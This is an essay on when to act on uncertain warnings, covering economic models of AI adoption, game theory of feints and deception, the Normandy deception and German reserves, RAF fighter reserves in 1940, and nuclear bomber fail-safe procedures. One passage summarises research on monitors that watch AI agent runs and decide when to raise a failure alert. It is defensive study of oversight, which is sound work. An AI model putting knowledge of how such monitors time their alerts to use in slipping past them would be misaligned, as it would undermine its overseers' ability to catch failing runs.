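People often use option value to argue for holding back. That was right in the valley, where building was irreversible and waiting was not. After a warning of danger, acting and waiting are usually both irreversible. Once a nurse has given a dose of vaccine in one town, it can't be sent to another, but infections that spread while the ministry waits can't be undone either. Holding the reserve keeps open the choice of where to send it, but may lose the chance to save what is now under threat.

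The threshold 16/(16 + D) reflects both how hard committing is to undo and how hard the harm in East is to repair, and neither takes priority in principle. Anything that makes committing harder to undo raises the 16, which is the loss from sending. If an hour's delay means a loss of 20 units, the threshold is 44% when nobody else can cover West. It would be 29% if other crews could, because the loss from sending would then be only 8. D is the loss from the delay, and it rises when the harm in East is harder to repair. If part of what may burn in the next hour is irreplaceable, so that D is 60 instead of 20, the threshold falls from 44% to 21%.

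A large irreversible harm does not always call for haste, because only the part that falls within the waiting time counts against waiting. If a flood may arrive in a week and ruin a city, there is time to spend an hour checking the forecast, provided that the defences can still go up afterwards. A small fire beside a fuel store leaves no time to check. In deciding whether to act on a warning, it is more useful to ask how much worse things will get before the next good piece of evidence arrives than how bad the worst case would be, which is what people often argue about.

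*Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, describes the same problem in regulation. A government that acts too early, on incomplete information, may lock in badly designed rules, but if it waits too long, the time for effective rules may have passed. An appeal to keep options open doesn't settle when to act unless it specifies which options and how long each will last.

### Where the evidence comes from

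In all these calculations, evidence arrives while the decision-maker waits. In practice, that depends on the threat. Two economic models of AI lead to different advice largely because they rest on different assumptions about whether waiting brings evidence. Both concern how fast a society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful, so adoption is the step that may be irreversible, and holding back is the protective course.

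Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy that can adopt a transformative technology one sector at a time. The technology may lead to a disaster, and if it does, some of the sectors using it will be unable to stop. Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one is coming. A sector should adopt the technology when its current gain exceeds the expected loss, which is the probability of a disaster at that moment multiplied by the probability of being unable to stop and by the loss that would follow.

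In a numerical example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20%, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it. Damages range from one to five times a sector's output. The best course is to reach full adoption after about 40 years if the technology raises annual growth by 0.6 percentage points, and after almost 60 years if it raises growth by 1.8 points. The probability of a disaster falls to about 3% by year 40 and about 1% by year 60.

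Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for adopting a faster-growing technology more slowly. They assume that damage grows with the technology's power, so faster growth makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also makes a few years' delay matter less compared with the enormous benefits that come later. Under their formula, however, the first sectors adopt the faster-growing technology sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, and adoption is slower only later. When possible damages are small compared with the benefits, faster growth speeds up adoption throughout.

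The model has a single planner and no rivals, so delay gives up some extra output but never rules out adopting later, and only waiting has option value. In the model, people also learn about the danger at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification because people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, and they list learning through early use among the questions for later work.

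Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption. His model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology, so nobody learns anything without adoption.

Suppose adoption gains 1 unit per period, the harm would be a loss of 4, and later gains count as much as present ones. Without any learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the harm is less than 25% likely. Now suppose the harm is 30% likely. Full adoption in the first period loses 0.2 on average (1 − 0.3 × 4), but it reveals whether adoption is harmful. If adoption is reversible, there is then a 70% chance of safely gaining another 1 in the second period and a 30% chance of stopping with no further loss. The average total is a gain of 0.5. Under these assumptions, adoption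 is worthwhile for any probability of harm up to 40%. Waiting would be a mistake, because the planner would learn nothing by it.

If adoption is irreversible, the planner does best to adopt in only part of the economy at first. Wider adoption makes any harm more likely to be discovered, but the discovery protects only the part of the economy that has not yet adopted. In this example, if the chance of harm is 20%, the best first step is to adopt in two thirds of the economy, whereas a planner who expected to learn nothing would adopt everywhere. If the chance is 26%, the best first step is to adopt in just under half, whereas a planner who expected to learn nothing would not adopt at all.

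Gans compares both sources of evidence with a case where nobody learns anything. In his comparison, an optimist is a planner who would adopt on present evidence, and a pessimist is one who would not.

| How the prospect of learning changes first-period adoption | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence comes from use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist who is not too pessimistic |
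| Evidence comes with time | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

The disagreement is therefore mainly about facts, and the answer may differ from one harm to another. Gans calls learning without adoption "lab learning" and accepts that it works for drugs and building materials, which behave much the same in tests as in use. He doubts that it works where people change their behaviour in response to the technology. A laboratory can test whether a chatbot writes school essays, but not what schools and pupils will do after several years of having it. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* concludes that small-scale experiments, run while people can still limit the damage, are better than a pause in development.

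That conclusion is reasonable for harms that are noticeable while still small. It is much weaker for a harm whose first clear sign could be a catastrophe, because the model assumes that the planners survive the first period and can act on what they learned. Delay has a weakness too, because a pause in training has the drawbacks of waiting and none of the benefit if nobody runs tests during it. Gans therefore recommends that any policy of delay ensure that the learning takes place.

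AI agents, programs that carry out a task through a series of actions, offer a small, measurable example of evidence that comes through exposure, because a supervisor learns whether an agent is going wrong mostly by letting it continue. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that estimates after each step how likely the run is to fail and decides whether to raise an alert or wait. They tested it on three sets of conversations and two sets of agent runs, one involving software tools and the other household tasks in a text-based simulation.

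A simple stopping rule raises an alert when the estimated probability of failure passes a cutoff. A more elaborate rule learns from past runs when to stop, using both the estimate and the content of the current run so far. The operator can change its setting, α, at any time. A higher α gives more weight to being right and generally leads to later alerts. On a combined measure of accuracy and earliness, the learned rule scored between 1% and 14% higher than the simple cutoff on all five sets.

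The results showed a trade-off between speed and accuracy. On the household tasks, a monitor that queried a large language model for an estimate after every step had the highest accuracy, 96.6%, against 94.3% for the learned rule. But its combined score was lower, 0.846 against 0.896, because it balanced accuracy and delay less well. The language model would suit an operator who had unlimited time and didn't mind its much higher running cost, but not one who needed to stop a failing run early.

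The evidence also tended to come late. Baidya and colleagues had three language models read the failed runs and rate how relevant each step was to the failure. The models rated only 5% to 11% of steps as highly relevant, and the first of these came, on average, between 59% and 84% of the way through the run. The models made these ratings with hindsight, but human readers who checked 50 runs found the same pattern. The ratings suggest that a supervisor who insists on clear evidence will often get it only after the agent has taken most of its actions. The training objective also treats a missed failure and a false alarm as equally bad. In the control room a miss is four times as bad, which would justify raising the alert on weaker evidence.

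## When the warning may be a diversion

An opponent can supply the evidence that a defender is waiting for. Someone planning to attack West, for example, could phone in a false report from East. The officer's best response depends on how often the attacker lies, which in turn depends on how the officer is likely to respond.

Game theorists deal with this circularity by looking for an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies where neither side could do better by changing only its own. In *Feints*, Hendricks and McAfee (2006) worked out the equilibrium for an attacker who can divide its force to mislead a defender.

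### A model of feints

The attacker has one unit of force to divide between two places. Only the attacker knows which place matters more to it. The model is easiest to follow if just one place matters at all, a version that Hendricks and McAfee also studied, with similar results. The defender is equally strong and cannot see how the attacker has divided its force. It sees a signal that points to one place or the other, and then divides its own force. The attacker's advantage is its force at the real target minus the defender's average force there:

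advantage = z − [p(z) × y + (1 − p(z)) × (1 − y)]

Let z be the share of the attacker's force that goes to the real target, p(z) the probability that the signal points there, and y the share of the defender's resources that goes wherever the signal points. An attacker that sends its whole force to one place reveals its target with certainty. To create any doubt, it must send some of that force to the other place, where it only serves to mislead the defender.

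In most economic models of signalling, everyone wants to make the same impression. For example, every established firm wants potential competitors to think its costs are low. In a feint, the impression an attacker wants to make depends on its target. If it is bound for West, it wants to look as if it is going East, and vice versa. The defender therefore can't treat signs of danger in one place as more suspicious than signs of danger in the other.

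Hendricks and McAfee give a business example from the 1870s, when the Standard Oil Trust controlled most of the transport and refining of Pennsylvania's oil. A group of producers planned a 110-mile pipeline to bypass the trust, and ran fake surveys so Standard would not know which route to block. The Tidewater pipeline opened in May 1879 and surprised Standard. If the producers had meant to build along the surveyed route, they would have wanted Standard to suspect the other one.

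The attacker's best strategy depends on how sensitive the signal is to the division of force. Hendricks and McAfee call a signal *noisy* if an attacker with, say, 70% of its force at one place has less than a 70% chance of being detected there, and *revealing* if the chance is higher.

When the signal is noisy, the attacker always feints, but it sends more than half its force to the real target because a small diversion already creates plenty of doubt. The signal is still right more often than wrong, so the defender puts more of its force where the signal points. For example, suppose the noisy function is p(z) = 2z − 3z² + 2z³. Against a defender who cares only about the average result, the attacker does best by sending 79% of its force to the real target. The signal is then right 69% of the time, and the defender puts all its force where the signal points.

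When the signal is revealing, no fixed plan works for the attacker. If it never feinted, the defender would trust the signal and meet every attack in full strength. A small feint would hardly affect the signal. If the attacker always made a large feint, the defender would learn to defend the place the signal didn't indicate. So the attacker has to choose unpredictably between sending everything to the real target and sending more than half its force to the other place while the rest makes the real attack.

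### A worked case

Suppose the signal function is p(z) = 3z² − 2z³, which is revealing. (This example applies Hendricks and McAfee's formulas but does not appear in their paper.) The attacker feints best by sending a quarter of its force to the real target and the rest to the other place. The signal then points to the real target with probability 5/32, or about 16%, and to the wrong place the rest of the time.

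The attacker will randomise only if an all-out attack and a feint are equally good. An all-out attack always produces a true signal, so its advantage is 1 − y. Setting this equal to the advantage from the feint gives

1 − y = 1/4 − [(5/32) × y + (27/32) × (1 − y)]

and therefore y = 17/18. A defender with 18 companies should send 17 to the place the signal indicates and one to the other. Against that defence, other ways of dividing the attacking force do worse:

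| Attacker's share at the real target | Chance the signal points there | Defender's average share there | Attacker's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15.6% | 19.4% | +5.6 points |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 84.4% | 80.6% | −5.6 points |
| 100% | 100% | 94.4% | +5.6 points |

The last company stops the attacker from profiting by feinting every time. If all 18 followed the signal, an all-out attack would gain nothing, so the attacker would always feint and, with about 21% of its force at the real target, have an advantage of 9.6 points. If the defender ignored the signal and split its companies equally, an all-out attack would have an advantage of 50 points, and the attacker would have no reason to feint. The signal would then be perfectly reliable, and the defender would do better to follow it.

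How often the attacker feints depends on the defender's attitude to risk. If the defender cares only about the average result, the attacker feints 16 times in 27 (59%), which makes the signal right exactly half the time. The signal's likelihood ratio falls to 1, even though the sensor works as well as before. On any one occasion, this defender would do equally well with any division of its force. But it still has to send 17 companies after the signal as a regular policy, because the signal is uninformative only while the attacker expects the defender to follow it.

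As the signal becomes perfectly revealing, the share of resources the defender puts at the indicated place falls to 3/4. The defender follows a better signal less closely because even a perfect signal shows only which place has the larger force. An attacker can be certain of producing a misleading signal by diverting just over half its troops, so the defender has to protect itself against the rest.

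### Risk aversion and stealth

A defender who especially fears having too little force at the real target will spread its force more evenly. Hendricks and McAfee found that this helps the attacker when the signal is noisy. In the earlier noisy example, suppose the defender values its force at the real target by the logarithm of that force's size, and so never leaves either place undefended. It then puts 84% of its force where the signal points, instead of 100%. The attacker responds with a smaller feint, sending 91% of its force to the real target, and the attacker's advantage rises from 9.6 points to about 18.

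With a revealing signal, the defender's fear of loss does not affect how well the attacker does. The defender must divide its force so that the attacker is indifferent, which in the worked case means sending 17/18 to the signalled place, whatever the defender's attitude to risk. That attitude changes only how often the attacker feints. Against the logarithmic defender, the attacker feints less than 7% of the time, because such a defender will leave as little as 1/18 of its force at the other place only if the signal is nearly always right.

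Less intuitively, the attacker can gain from either more stealth or less. As a signal becomes extremely noisy, the defender splits its force equally, the attacker sends almost everything to the real target, and the attacker's advantage approaches half its force. The advantage is zero if the chance of detection matches the share of force, but rises to a quarter of the attacker's force if the signal becomes perfectly revealing. Among revealing signals, the attacker always prefers the more revealing one, because false signals are then easier to produce. Among noisy signals, Hendricks and McAfee proved that the attacker prefers more noise when the defender is indifferent to risk, but could not prove it for every defender.

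Better surveillance can leave a defender worse off if it only shows where the attacker has put its resources, because the attacker can position troops, ships or network traffic to mislead. A source who had read the attacker's orders would reveal the actual target, however the attacker divided its forces.

### Lies that fool a careful defender

In Hendricks and McAfee's model, the attacker must use up some of its force to mislead the defender, but a false message from a spy may require almost no resources. Game theorists call such messages *cheap talk*. Earlier work had shown that cheap talk should have no effect when the two sides' interests are directly opposed and both are fully rational, because the defender knows that the attacker would send whatever message suited it and so ignores every message.

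Vincent Crawford's *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2003), which Hendricks and McAfee's work prompted, explains how a lie can still succeed. Some players in his model are naive and follow simple habits, such as always telling the truth or always believing what they hear. The sophisticated players know how common naive players are but cannot tell whether they are facing one.

As a simplified example, suppose 70% of attackers naively reveal their target and the other 30% are sophisticated and always lie. A defender who believes every message stops 70% of the attacks, while one who always does the opposite stops only 30%. A sophisticated defender should therefore believe the messages, even though every sophisticated attacker will fool it. If more than half of attackers were sophisticated, they could lie often enough to make the messages useless.

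In this example, a defender fooled by a lie has not made a mistake. It accepts losing to the cleverest opponents because it does well against the rest. Crawford's main example is the Normandy landings, and in some versions of his model even sophisticated Germans defend Calais while sophisticated Allies attack Normandy. But a population of naive attackers is a doubtful model for a war in which each side had studied one particular opponent for years.

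### Watching the attacker move

Defenders often see more than one signal and can reinforce as an attacker approaches. *Deceptive Path Planning* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, 2025) models an attacker who crosses a map towards one of two possible targets. During each stage, the defender receives new resources in proportion to the time the stage takes, and must place them permanently at one target. The attacker wants to find as few resources as possible at its real target when it arrives. A deceptive detour takes time, so it also gives the defender more resources to place.

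In equilibrium, the defender allocates resources based on the attacker's progress towards the target that seemed more likely at the start. Progress counts only if it brings the attacker closer to that target than it has ever been. If a four-hour march brings the attacker three hours closer, the defender reinforces that target with probability 3/4 and the other with probability 1/4. If the attacker then turns back and covers the same ground again, it makes no new progress, so the defender sends new resources to the other target.

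Under this rule, an attacker heading for the more likely target faces as many resources on average as if the defender had known its destination from the start, so it gains nothing by wandering. An attacker heading for the less likely target may still gain by first taking a route that leads towards both. In one test on a grid with obstacles, the attacker had a 60% chance of heading for one target and a 40% chance of heading for the other. The defender placed an average of 15 units at the more likely target when the attacker was heading there, but only 6 at the less likely target when the attacker was heading there instead.

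Rostobaya and colleagues compared this with a defender who assumes the attacker is moving efficiently toward its goal, and who always reinforces whichever target then seems more probable. That defender placed an average of 8.3 units at the more likely target and 15 at the other. Weighted by each target's probability, the average is 11 units, compared with 11.4 for the equilibrium rule. Allowing for deception therefore gained the defender little in this test, and nothing when the grid had no obstacles. The attacker did better by keeping to a route that suited both targets than by heading straight for the false one, but did best with the equilibrium mixture of routes.

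A defender's own movements also give information away. Pan, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games*, studied the reverse problem, in which the defender knows which asset is real and the attacker has to infer it from where the defender places resources. In their two-asset example, the attacker initially thinks there is a 20% chance that asset A is the real one. The defender places its first resources at the decoy 29% of the time if A is real and 16% of the time if B is real. An attacker who sees resources go to A is then only 53% confident that A is real, which leaves it indifferent about which way to go at a later fork.

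The defender's average score was −16.7 with these occasional decoys, and would have been −20.6 if the attacker had known the real asset. Always reinforcing the real asset would score just as well against an attacker who kept to the equilibrium strategy. But an attacker who noticed this pattern could identify the asset from the first move and lower the score to −20.6.

*Deception and Counter Deception in Adversarial Graph Traversal Game* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and Shishika, 2026) models a game in which the attacker hides its destination and the defender hides which roads it can obstruct. Obstructing a road slows the attacker but may also reveal what else the defender can do, and some changes to the roads may be irreversible. Each side has to weigh the immediate effect of a move against what the other will learn from it. This gives the defender a reason to hold protection back even when it does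 not doubt the threat.

### Normandy: where to put the armour

The Allied invasion of France in June 1944 is the best-known case of a defender holding back for fear of a diversion. The Allies landed in Normandy, but their deception plan, Operation Fortitude, was meant to persuade the Germans that the main landing would come at the Pas de Calais, the French coast nearest England. As Hendricks and McAfee recount, the Allies invented an army group under General George Patton in south-east England, with inflatable tanks, dummy landing craft and heavy radio traffic. They also passed false information to German agents and dropped twice as many bombs around Calais as in Normandy. A separate part of the plan threatened Norway.

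Field Marshal Gerd von Rundstedt was the German commander-in-chief in the west. Under him, Field Marshal Erwin Rommel's Army Group B defended the coast from the Netherlands to the Loire, with Fifteenth Army around the Pas de Calais and Seventh Army in Normandy and Brittany. The two men disagreed about where to keep the armoured divisions.

General Leo Geyr von Schweppenburg, who commanded the armoured forces in the west, wanted most of them inland near Paris. There they would be out of range of naval guns and could attack in strength once it was clear which landing was the main one. Rundstedt broadly agreed. Rommel had fought under Allied air attack in North Africa and expected aircraft to stop any long march to the coast. He thought the Germans would have to defeat the landing on the beaches, probably on the first day, so he wanted the armour within a few hours of the beaches.

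Geyr wanted to hold the divisions inland because nobody knew where the Allies would land. They might then arrive too late, as Rommel feared, but Rommel's plan would have required them to take up positions along hundreds of miles of coast before anyone knew which part of it mattered.

In late April Hitler divided the armour. Rommel received three armoured divisions, but only the 21st Panzer was near the beaches where the Allies were to land. Three went to southern France. Another four mobile divisions formed a reserve that nobody could move without permission from the armed forces high command, and in practice from Hitler. These included the 12th SS Panzer Division, between the Seine and Caen, and the Panzer Lehr Division, 150 kilometres or more from the beaches. Rundstedt was therefore responsible for the whole front but did not control its main reserve, and Rommel had too few armoured divisions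 to carry out his plan.

### The hours lost on 6 June

Allied paratroops landed soon after midnight on 6 June. Before dawn Rundstedt ordered the 12th SS and Panzer Lehr to start for the coast and asked the high command to approve. General Alfred Jodl, its chief of operations, stopped the divisions because he was not convinced this was the main invasion. Hitler was asleep, and his staff did not wake him. Permission came in the afternoon, about ten hours after Rundstedt had asked.

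The 12th SS first attacked on 7 June, when it stopped a Canadian advance north-west of Caen. Panzer Lehr marched partly in daylight under air attack and took another day or two to enter the battle in strength.

Those ten hours caused only part of the failure, since the 21st Panzer Division did not need Hitler's permission and was also late. It spent the morning moving against the paratroops east of the river Orne and then had to turn back through Caen to face the beaches. Its main attack came in the late afternoon. One group reached the sea between two of the landing areas but was isolated and withdrew. Rommel, who might have given clearer orders, was at home in Germany because his staff had judged the weather too bad for a landing.

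An earlier release might have allowed part of the 12th SS to attack on the evening of 6 June instead of the next day, which could have put the British and Canadians in more danger. It is much less likely to have defeated the landings, because by then more than 150,000 Allied troops were ashore, supported by heavy naval guns and control of the air. Fortitude made it easier for Jodl to believe in a second landing, but the delay also depended on a chain of command in which only Hitler, who was asleep, could overrule him.

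### The weeks lost by Fifteenth Army

The infantry at the Pas de Calais waited far longer. Hendricks and McAfee say 19 divisions remained there after the invasion. Fifteenth Army did send an infantry division from near Le Havre, which crossed the Seine within days, and the 2nd Panzer Division, which arrived from the Amiens area in the second week. But infantry divisions began to leave for Normandy in large numbers only in late July, about the time the Americans broke out of the beachhead.

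The clearest change of mind came on 10 June, a few days after the landing, when the German high command halted several formations it had decided to move to Normandy, including the 1st SS Panzer Division from Belgium. Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom the Germans trusted as an agent but who worked for British intelligence under the name Garbo, had just sent them a long report in which he argued that the Normandy landing was meant to draw the German reserves away, and that Patton's army group was waiting to strike elsewhere once they had gone.

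The high command renewed this delay day after day, and Hitler's sleeping habits did not cause it. It was more serious than the ten-hour delay, which affected the arrival of two divisions in the first two days. Holding Fifteenth Army back affected the balance of forces for most of the campaign, while German units in Normandy wore out faster than replacements reached them. Eisenhower, the Allied supreme commander, wrote in his official report that the Allies might have been defeated if the army had arrived in June or July.

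### How much did Fortitude cause?

The argument that Fortitude worked rests largely on the period after 6 June. Roger Hesketh, who worked on the deception at Allied headquarters and wrote its internal history, credited it with keeping the German divisions in place. Michael Howard's official British history, *Strategic Deception in the Second World War* (1990), also treated it as a major success. Before the landing, the Allies only had to confirm what many German officers already believed, but afterwards they had to maintain that belief while a very large army fought in Normandy.

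They could do so because the Germans overestimated the number of Allied divisions in Britain by at least half. Even if the Germans believed Calais was the natural place to land, they would not have kept 19 divisions there had they known that the Allies had no second invasion force. The invented army group convinced them that one existed. When real divisions that the Germans had assigned to it began to appear in Normandy, the Allies explained that these had been transferred, and invented others to replace them.

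Some historians, including Mary Kathryn Barbier in *D-Day Deception* (2007), think popular accounts give Fortitude too much credit. The Pas de Calais offered the shortest sea crossing, the best air cover and the most direct route to Germany. It also contained launching sites for the V-1 flying bombs, which began to fall on London in mid-June and gave the Allies another reason to land there. In November 1943, before Fortitude began, Hitler had already named the area as the probable scene of the decisive battle. The deception also did not stop him from worrying about Normandy in the spring of 1944, when the Germans sent reinforcements there.

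The famous dummy tanks and landing craft probably did little, because few German aircraft got through to photograph them. Most of the deception came through the false agents and, to a lesser extent, the radio traffic. Garbo's part in the reversal of 10 June is hard to isolate, because other reports suggested the same thing at about that time. Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel, head of the high command, agreed after the war that Garbo's message almost certainly explained the decision, but he was a prisoner being asked about one message among many, at least a year later.

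A further objection is that Fifteenth Army could not have moved quickly anyway. Allied bombers had wrecked much of the French railway system and the bridges over the lower Seine, and the Resistance sabotaged what was left. Many of the infantry divisions had little transport of their own. If the Germans had decided on 7 June to send everything to Normandy, the units would have arrived slowly, a few at a time, tired and with heavy losses on the way.

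Damaged railways would have delayed Fifteenth Army by days or weeks, which reduces the effect that can be credited to Fortitude, but they do not explain why the divisions were ordered to stay. In the second week of June, Hitler ordered two SS armoured divisions from the eastern front to Normandy. They crossed most of Europe and attacked before the end of the month, while infantry much closer to Normandy remained in place.

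The evidence best supports several causes for the German delay. Geography and Hitler's own expectations made a landing at Calais plausible. Fortitude's distinctive contribution was the false estimate of Allied strength that kept it plausible after 6 June, although German intelligence had already been counting too many divisions. Air power then limited what the Germans could have gained by seeing through the deception. No one can say how many days each cause added, because they all operated in the same campaign.

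### Was holding back reasonable?

Hendricks and McAfee classify Normandy as a case with a noisy signal. This is reasonable in one respect, because the Allies put most of their real strength into Normandy and relatively little into the diversion. But their invented army group was largely fictional rather than detached from the invasion force, which makes the case closer to Crawford's model. The deception also did the most damage after the attack had begun.

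Hendricks and McAfee describe another variant, in which a firm first launches an inferior product, hoping its rival will spend everything on copying it, and then launches the better one. The rival protects itself by holding back some of its resources. If the Allies had expected the Germans to send every division to the first landing, they would have had good reason to make that landing the diversion. Some German caution was therefore sound, even though no second landing was coming.

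This justifies caution about Calais better than it justifies the delay to the armour on 6 June. The beachhead was growing stronger by the hour, so waiting was very harmful, and Jodl was unlikely to get conclusive evidence that morning. Rundstedt had asked to move two divisions nearer the coast, which would not yet have committed them to fight there. Even an officer who thought Normandy was probably a diversion should have let them start moving.

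The decision to keep Fifteenth Army at Calais is harder to judge. Suppose, for illustration, that a division at Calais would be three times as useful against a second landing as it would be in Normandy, and useless if none came. Keeping it at Calais is then right if the chance of a second landing is above one in three. Given the Germans' figures for Allied strength, a higher estimate was defensible in the second week of June.

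The estimated chance of a second landing should normally have fallen as time passed without one. If the chance was 60% at first, and any second landing was equally likely at any time in the following four weeks, it would have been 43% after two quiet weeks and 27% after three. By early July, with about a million Allied troops ashore in Normandy, the case for keeping most of Fifteenth Army at Calais would have been weak.

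Garbo's story was well designed to keep the Germans from concluding that no landing was coming at Calais. If Patton was waiting for the German reserves to leave, a quiet week there showed only that they had not left yet. The high command could have gone on believing the story indefinitely, because they could disprove it only by moving the divisions away and finding that nobody landed.

The Germans could still have tested the belief by checking the number of Allied divisions, and their failure here was more serious. Reports from several agents seemed to confirm one another, but British intelligence controlled practically the whole German network in Britain, so ten reports from it were worth little more than one. The Luftwaffe could not check the reports independently, and the high command did not lower its confidence to allow for that. Holding the infantry at Calais for the first two or three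 weeks was reasonable on the evidence the Germans had, but they kept most of it there until late July, which was unreasonable because by then their case depended on an army that no source outside British control had reliably seen.

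## Committing part of the reserve, or committing reversibly

On the morning of 6 June, Rundstedt asked to move two armoured divisions towards the coast. This would have been a partial commitment, because the divisions could still have turned round. The high command could also have made a partial commitment in June by sending half of Fifteenth Army's infantry to Normandy and keeping half at Calais. Dividing a reserve guards against a wrong guess by covering two places at once, with a smaller force in each, while a reversible step does so by keeping the reserve together and delaying the decision about where to use it.

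### When dividing works

Suppose the duty officer knows that either East or West is in danger, but not which, and thinks both equally likely. Sending all ten crews to one district would prevent a loss of 80 units if that district is the one in danger, and nothing otherwise. Whether to send five to each instead depends on how much of that loss five crews could prevent.

At many fires the first crews to arrive prevent most of the loss. Suppose the loss prevented is 80 units times the square root of the share of crews sent. An officer who sends five of the ten crews to each district then saves about 57 units whichever district is in danger. Sending all ten to one district saves 80 half of the time, or 40 on average. But if the fire takes at least seven crews to contain, dividing them equally saves nothing, while sending all ten to one district still saves 40 on average.

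| What each extra crew adds | Five crews to each district | All ten to one district (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than the one before (square root) | 57 | 40 |
| The same as the one before | 40 | 40 |
| Nothing until there are seven | 0 | 40 |

If every crew adds the same amount of protection, dividing the crews removes the gamble but does not improve the expected outcome. An officer who fears a large loss may still prefer to divide them.

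Dividing the crews helps less as the odds become less even. With the square-root curve and a 75% chance that the danger is in East, the best division is nine crews to East and one to West. It saves about 63 units on average, against 60 for sending all ten East. If the chance is above about 86%, sending all ten East is best.

If the crews can split up, the officer can send only some of them to East. The report from East was 15.5% likely to be true, too low to justify sending all ten crews while West might need them. Suppose the square-root curve applies in both districts and each crew sent adds 0.8 units of loss. Sending two crews then gives an average loss of about 9.3 units, compared with 12.4 for sending none and 16 for sending all ten. But if East needs at least seven crews, sending two achieves nothing there, and the average loss is at least 14 units.

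Before dividing its reserve, an organisation has to know the smallest force that would make a difference. If a fire in either district would need seven crews, fourteen could cover both districts, but ten split equally would protect neither.

### Fighter Command's northern squadrons

In the summer of 1940 Fighter Command, the part of the Royal Air Force (RAF) that defended Britain against air attack, had to place its squadrons without knowing where the German air force would strike. *Airpower in Your Hip Pocket* (Stohry, 1990), a study of air reserves, explains that the Germans could attack targets in several regions or mass their bombers against London. Hugh Dowding, who led Fighter Command, expected the worst fighting in the south-east, because German single-engined fighters flying from France could not go much further. He gave that area to No. 11 Group, under Keith Park. Other groups guarded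 the rest of the country and could reinforce Park when all his aircraft were in the air.

Keeping squadrons in the north took less from the south than it might seem. Dowding sent tired squadrons to the quieter sectors for a few weeks to rest and train, and they could guard the northern coast while they recovered. He also kept about 200 fighters as spares. By Stohry's count, the Luftwaffe had slightly more fighters in operation than the RAF, but the RAF had a third more once the spares are included. The spares replaced lost aircraft rather than guarding any area, so they served Clausewitz's other purpose for a reserve, which was to prolong the fight.

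On 15 August Luftflotte 5, the German air fleet in Norway and Denmark, sent two forces of bombers across the North Sea. Its single-engined fighters could not escort them that far. According to the RAF, the Germans accepted this risk because they thought Fighter Command had stripped the north of squadrons to strengthen the south.

Bunker 13's *August 15 1940*, a local history of the raid, quotes an account of how the defenders responded. Shortly after noon, radar detected twenty or more aircraft over 90 miles away, opposite the Firth of Forth. The estimate later rose to thirty, but about a hundred were on their way. The Germans had sent seaplanes towards Scotland as a diversion, but a navigation error brought the bombers close to the seaplanes, so the diversion helped to reveal the attack. The controller had an hour to get his squadrons into position, and they inflicted heavy losses.

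Further south, some fifty bombers from Denmark met fighters from several squadrons but still reached the airfield at Driffield in Yorkshire, according to *Thursday 15 August 1940*, an online history of the day. Luftflotte 5 nevertheless gave up daylight bombing of Britain. Most of its bombers moved to France towards the end of August, as Bunker 13 also recounts, so the victory in the north gave the Germans more aircraft to use against the south.

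The RAF Museum's *The Battle of Britain Phase Three* describes Luftflotte 5's attacks as "diversionary support" for the main offensive. A diversion can work by drawing defenders away from the main attack, or by doing damage in a place they have left undefended. The northern squadrons prevented both because they could meet the raid without help from Park. If Dowding had committed everything to the south-east, where he rightly expected the main attack, Luftflotte 5 could have bombed northern towns and airfields with little opposition.

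The objection to spreading fighters around the country was that a few could not stop a large raid. *Chapter XII* of *The Defence of the United Kingdom*, Basil Collier's official history, gives an example from 13 August. A squadron from Hornchurch attacked the rear of a bomber formation over the Thames estuary with good effect, but it had too few aircraft to head off the leaders, which went on to bomb the airfield at Eastchurch.

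Stohry concludes that a commander should commit an air reserve in mass. His example is 15 September, when the Luftwaffe launched a mass raid on London and met 200 to 300 British fighters. Winston Churchill, visiting Park's headquarters, asked what other reserves there were, and Park told him there were none. By then Dowding had stopped rotating whole squadrons because of heavy losses and was using the quieter sectors to train replacement pilots for the squadrons in the south-east.

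The two days support different ways of dividing the force because the attackers were different. In the north the bombers had no single-engined escorts and were vulnerable to a few squadrons, so keeping a modest force there was very valuable. Over London the bombers had strong escorts, and extra squadrons could achieve more by arriving together than one at a time. Park's answer also applied only to his own group. Fighter Command still had squadrons elsewhere, though many were too tired or inexperienced to help much over London.

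### Bombers that turned back

Dividing a reserve doesn't help when committing half of it is as bad as committing all of it. For example, a government that fired half of its nuclear missiles because of a false radar echo would still start a war.

In the 1950s Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled America's long-range nuclear bombers, faced this as a practical problem. A surprise attack could destroy the bombers on the ground, so they had to take off on warning, and the warning might be false. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, studied the bombers' vulnerability for several years. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950s and 1960s* (1956) recommended 50 connected measures to give SAC more warning, get more aircraft away in time and help the force recover after an attack.

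This work led to a procedure that the Air Force first called "fail-safe" and later "positive control". On a warning, the bombers took off and flew towards their targets as far as a fixed point outside Soviet territory. Crews turned back there unless they received a coded order to continue.

The most important part of this design is what crews do when they receive no message. Under fail-safe, a broken radio only removed one bomber from the attack, whereas it could have started a war if crews had left with orders to attack unless recalled. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* therefore called positive signals essential to avoid war "by accident or miscalculation". But under this rule an enemy could also stop the bombers by destroying the headquarters that would send the order, so RAND also wanted the centres of decision, and the communications between them, to survive an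 attack.

In 1958, General Thomas White, the Air Force's chief of staff, explained the advantage of forces that can be recalled to the other service chiefs (*Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, published by the State Department). He expected the next generation of warning radars to show false targets. The Air Force would not want to launch missiles on a warning that might be false, because it could not turn them back. It could launch bombers instead, so that part of its force would be safely in the air if the attack was real.

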